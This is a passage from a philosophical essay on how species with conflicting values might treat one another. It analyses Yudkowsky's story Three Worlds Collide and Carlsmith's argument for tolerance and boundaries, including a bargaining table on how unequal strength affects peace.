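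This is Sagan's argument with a more demanding conclusion, and it has the same gap, because becoming morally better is only one way to survive. The definition of a post-person is also a problem, because a being that always acts on its moral reasoning may reason badly. A fanatic who never wavers, for example, is more consistent than most of us, but we would be worse off if he taught us. Ćirković and Katić do require the reasoning to be correct, but they leave open whether post-persons would know more about morality than we do.

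Ćirković and Katić also say that if we found the aliens' values superior, accepting them would be like a religious conversion after long conversation, and would have to be entirely free and sincere. Williams's managers offer no such choice. They are closer to Persson and Savulescu, who think moral enhancement should be compulsory, like some childhood vaccinations. Someone convinced by the visitors' arguments would have learned something, but someone whose prejudices they had removed overnight might behave better without being able to explain why the new values deserved acceptance.

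### The Babyeaters

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), humans meet one alien species that they want to reform and another that wants to reform them. Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, wrote the story partly to illustrate his views about the nature of morality.

A human research ship visits an exploded star and finds an alien ship there. The aliens send an enormous archive of text and images, and a program soon translates their language with a reported confidence of 70 per cent. Their first message seems absurd, because it notes that the humans have not attacked and concludes that they must eat babies. By the next day, the crew have learned that the translation was nearly right. The aliens eat their own children, who are old enough to talk and who beg for their lives.

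In *The Baby-Eating Aliens*, the first of the story's eight parts, the ship's psychologist explains how this evolved. The aliens' ancestors produced hundreds of young at a time. They learned to farm and kept the tribe's young in a shared pen, but could not feed them all. Each parent gained by adding more young to the pen, but the tribe gained by killing most of them and feeding the rest well, so tribes punished any parent who spared its own. Honour and friendship later developed from the same emotions, and the aliens' word for "good" literally means "to eat children". They could now use technology to limit births, but they regard the killing as a holy sacrifice.

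Yudkowsky has admitted that he needed baby-eating aliens for his plot and worked out the explanation afterwards, so the story is poor evidence that such a species could evolve. It is better evidence that we could understand one. The crew can follow the Babyeaters' reasoning because, as the principle of charity requires, the two species agree about much else. Both know that farms produce limited food and that a trade should benefit both sides. The Babyeaters also love their children, but think a good parent overcomes this love.

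They are also peaceful among themselves. Their last war ended when those who accepted the scientific method had killed everyone who did not. They have survived their own technology, as Sagan hoped aliens would, and they act on their moral beliefs even when they suffer terribly for it. By these measures they look like good candidates for post-persons.

One of the crew asks whether the Babyeaters could be persuaded that they are wrong, and the psychologist thinks success might be worse than failure. The Babyeaters have no idea of forgiveness, and use the same symbol for "mercy" and "wrong". If they saw the killing as we do, they would hunt one another down until none were left. A true moral belief could therefore destroy a society that had no way of living with its guilt.

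### The Superhappies' offer

A third ship then arrives from a far more advanced species, the Superhappies, who have abolished suffering among themselves and find it unbearable in others. Humans let their children feel pain, and the Superhappies are about as horrified by this as the humans are by the Babyeaters. They propose that all three species change:

| Species | Proposed changes |
|---|---|
| Babyeaters | Eat their young only before they become conscious |
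| Humans | Give up physical pain, embarrassment and some other kinds of suffering; eat young that are not yet conscious |
| Superhappies | Learn to enjoy art, humour and more complicated pleasures; eat young that are not yet conscious |

The offer looks fair because everyone gives something up and takes on something that another species values, but the Superhappies are not really bargaining, since they will get their way whatever the others answer. When the Babyeaters refuse, the Superhappies decide to change them anyway. The human commander, Akon, agrees, knowing that the Superhappies could do the same to humanity.

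In the comments on *Three Worlds Decide*, the fifth part, readers raised other objections. One thought that alien art and jokes were worthless compensation for losing one's identity. Another suggested letting humans keep the ability to feel pain, switched off unless they chose to use it. A third wondered what would become of the Superhappies if they met one species after another. If each bargain left them with half of their previous values, they would have less than a thousandth of their original ones after ten.

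Yudkowsky wrote two endings. He told readers that the second would count as what really happened in the story only if someone suggested it before he posted the first. Both endings depend on the Confessor, an officer who guards the crew's sanity and carries a stun weapon.

In the "Normal Ending", the Confessor stuns the ship's pilot, and humanity accepts the bargain. Many people kill themselves before the change, including a quarter of the crew. Everyone else waits for the Superhappies to end their sorrows.

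In the "True Ending", the Confessor stuns Akon and takes command. The crew have discovered how to make a star explode. They return to Huygens, the human colony they came from, and destroy its star. This cuts the only known route between the Superhappies and the rest of humanity, but many of the colony's inhabitants cannot leave in time. The Superhappies can still reach the Babyeaters and will change them.

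The Confessor makes the same choice as the resisters, and the people who die because of it are human. Loyalty to humanity does not determine how many humans he may sacrifice to keep the others as they are. Grau similarly concedes, when discussing Williams, that being human can matter morally without determining when it matters or how much.

The True Ending also depends on a double standard. Its humans refuse to let the Superhappies change them by force, but are content for them to force the Babyeaters to stop. The humans could argue that being eaten alive is much worse than ordinary pain. The Superhappies would probably agree, but say that both should end.

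An anonymous analysis of the story on the wiki All The Tropes argues that Yudkowsky made the Superhappies too appealing for his purpose. People usually fear that a life of constant pleasure would be passive and solitary, but the Superhappies have friends, make discoveries and welcome strangers. If their lives are that good, the collaborators may have been right, although the suicides suggest that many people could not see the change as a continuation of their own lives.

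The choice is so stark partly because Yudkowsky assumes that translation takes a day and that the members of each species agree with one another. No Babyeater faction wants to spare the children, and no Superhappy thinks humans should decide for themselves. According to the 2011 paper on contact, real aliens may be as divided as we are, in which case each side might find allies on the other. Moral argument is also useless from the start in the story, and the humans spend less than a year trying it, so the story cannot show that argument would fail between real species.

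### Living side by side without agreeing

Williams mentions a possibility that the Superhappies never consider. Humans and visitors might share some universal principles but still be too different to live together, so they might agree to live apart and not attack each other. Neither would then have to decide whose values were better.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith develops this idea in an essay about how humans should treat AI systems with different values, though his argument applies to any two parties. He compares Bostrom's paperclip maker with a utilitarian who wants to fill the universe with the greatest possible pleasure. Both could use the atoms in your body for their goals. Carlsmith thinks most people are nicer than this, because they give some weight to what others want, even others whose values they do not share. If the aliens do not want to die, that is itself a reason not to kill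 them.

Carlsmith thinks we should respect boundaries, such as those around a person's body, home or country. This means not killing people, stealing from them or interfering with how they use what is theirs. It does not mean giving everyone what they want, since some people want to torture others. He imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people whose main wish is to fill their garages with paperclips. Their neighbours may think this a waste of money, but a liberal society would leave them alone. He thinks a human who woke up among peaceful aliens with the same hobby should mostly leave them alone too, even if the human had the power to take over.

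Suppose the paperclip lovers became rich by honest means and ended up owning most of the galaxy. Carlsmith would regard a galaxy of paperclips as a catastrophic waste. But he thinks losing a fair competition for unclaimed stars does not justify the same response as being murdered for one's own planet. On this view, Williams's managers are wrong to enter our minds without permission, however good their values are. They could instead open schools here, or settle an empty planet and let us see how much better they lived.

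Carlsmith allows people to cross a boundary to prevent a worse violation inside it, such as parents torturing their children at home. He notes that Yudkowsky gave his humans this kind of reason to intervene, because the Babyeaters' victims are conscious and suffer. But the Superhappies can use the same exception against us, since human children have not consented to pain, just as Babyeater children have not consented to being eaten.

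We could reply that most human children grow up and can decide for themselves whether a life with some pain was worth having, whereas about 99 of every hundred Babyeater children are killed before they can. The survivors approve of the killing, but they are the ones it spared. This difference between the two cases is real, though it would not satisfy a Superhappy thinking of a child in pain today. Tolerance therefore cannot avoid every dispute about values, because the parties have to agree on what counts as a violation. Carlsmith admits that his liberalism takes a side on such questions.

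### When one side is far stronger

Boundaries also need something to maintain them, which in Carlsmith's account can be either force or ethics. When two parties have similar strength, tolerance benefits both by avoiding the losses of a fight, even if neither cares about the other. The stronger side gains less from tolerance as the gap in strength widens.

Suppose that two civilisations have to divide 100 units of resources. A mediator gives each of them what it could expect from a war, plus half of what they save by avoiding one. (The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution in 1950 that gives this result in simple cases.)

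| | Stronger side expects from war | Weaker side expects from war | Division by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal strength | 30 | 30 | 50 and 50 |
| One side much stronger | 90 | 0 | 95 and 5 |
| One side overwhelmingly stronger | 99 | 0 | 99.5 and 0.5 |

When the two sides are equally strong, both gain 20 units by making peace. In the last case, the stronger side gains only half a unit, and even a small dislike of its neighbour might outweigh that. The weaker side would have to rely on kindness, like Hume's powerless creatures.

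A civilisation that had practised tolerance among its own members for a million years might have come to value it for its own sake, and leave us alone even though it gained nothing by doing so. But kindness can also lead a civilisation to interfere, as it does with the Superhappies. To be safe with a much stronger neighbour, we would need it to care about our wishes as well as our welfare, even when it was sure that our wishes were bad for us.

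Carlsmith hopes that humans and AI systems will go through a stage in which neither can dominate the other, and that the habits of tolerance they form then will be useful in practice. Humans and a civilisation millions of years older would not go through such a stage unless the older civilisation chose to create one, perhaps by giving us the means to defend ourselves before telling us what it thought of our ethics.
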